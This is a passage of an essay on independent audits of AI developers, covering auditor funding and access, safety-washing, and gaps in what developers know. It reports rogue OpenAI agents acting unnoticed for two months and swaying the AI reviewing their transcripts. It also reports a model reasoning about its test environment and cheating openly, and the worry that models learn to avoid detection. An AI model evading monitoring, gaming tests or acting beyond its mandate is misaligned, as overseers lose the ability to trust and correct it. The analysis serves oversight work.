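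The scheme therefore depends on a government that often learns what auditors missed. In Gujarat, back-checks revealed this by measuring the same chimneys again. For AI models, the information would have to come from incidents, whistleblowers or a second audit. The scheme also assumes that companies can tell good auditors from bad ones and that the government pays for the audits. Neither the AI Office nor any American agency currently pays for audits of this kind.

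METR avoids part of the problem by taking no money from AI companies. It is funded mostly by donations, along with a small contract with the AI Office. But it uses large amounts of free computing from the developers, in the form of tokens, and needs their consent to study unreleased models. Rumman Chowdhury, a former US science envoy for AI, told Reuters that evaluators know this privileged access "comes at a cost". If a central fund paid auditors, developers would no longer control the fees but would still control access.

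There are also few organizations able to audit AI developers, and few developers to audit. Brundage and colleagues note that Enron's and Wirecard's auditors earned most of their revenue from a small number of large clients. An evaluator with only two or three possible hosts cannot risk offending any of them. If the law required audits, the shortage of auditors could help them, because a developer whose auditor resigned would struggle to find another. It could also make it hard to ban a bad auditor, as the SEC found with the Chinese affiliates of the big accounting firms. As long as audits are voluntary, a developer that loses its auditor can do without one.

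Companies can also use voluntary audits for safety-washing, in which a company uses an outsider's name to look safer than the outsider found it to be. OpenAI presents its November agreements as support for its commitments under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page agreement that the big developers signed in September 2026. The accord calls for independent evaluation but does not specify how it should work. Apollo Research's *Scheming research* reports that its test of GPT-5.6 Sol showed no evidence of a substantially higher risk of catastrophic scheming than in the comparison models. A press office could easily shorten even this careful finding to "no evidence of scheming". Auditors can make this harder by printing the level of assurance, the scope and the company's rights over the text beside the conclusion, as METR did with its note on independence.

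### Questions the developer cannot answer

All of these kinds of pressure work on a company that has an answer and would rather withhold it, but an AI developer often has no answer. Engineers design the training process, but the resulting behavior can surprise them, and they may not be able to explain it afterwards. In November 2026, for example, OpenAI reported that one of its models had performed unevenly across different kinds of research task, and that the company had not found the exact cause.

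OpenAI's agents were active for two months before they reached Hugging Face, and the company had not realized what they were doing, so no threat in the first month would have made it confess. OpenAI eventually gave outside investigators more than 1,000 very long transcripts, which they used AI to read. METR's chief scientist described that analysis as credulous because the rogue agents' reasoning often swayed the AI. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood wrote afterwards that good approaches to overseeing large groups of agents were lacking.

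An AAL-4 audit, the highest level of assurance, could establish that a company was not deceiving anyone, but the company might still be honestly wrong about its model. A fault in an aircraft stays where it is while engineers look for it, but a model may behave differently when it recognizes a test. METR saw considerable signs that GPT-5.6 Sol was aware of its situation and reasoned about the test environment. METR took some comfort from how openly the model misbehaved, since a developer that catches crude cheating would probably notice worse misbehavior. But METR added that it might worry more about a future model with a much cleaner record, because that model could have learned not to get caught.

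Drawing an adverse inference from a missing answer is unfair to a company that does not know the answer, and it can be harmful if it teaches companies to make up confident ones. Auditors can instead ask how the company would know. If a developer states that its models have never tried to evade monitoring, the auditor can have someone plant a few attempts among ordinary sessions and count how many the monitors catch. Apollo's assessment includes a claim of this kind, that OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind any subversion. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) lists protection against blind spots as one purpose of outside assessment, so a developer that refuses such a test would have to explain why it does not want the result.
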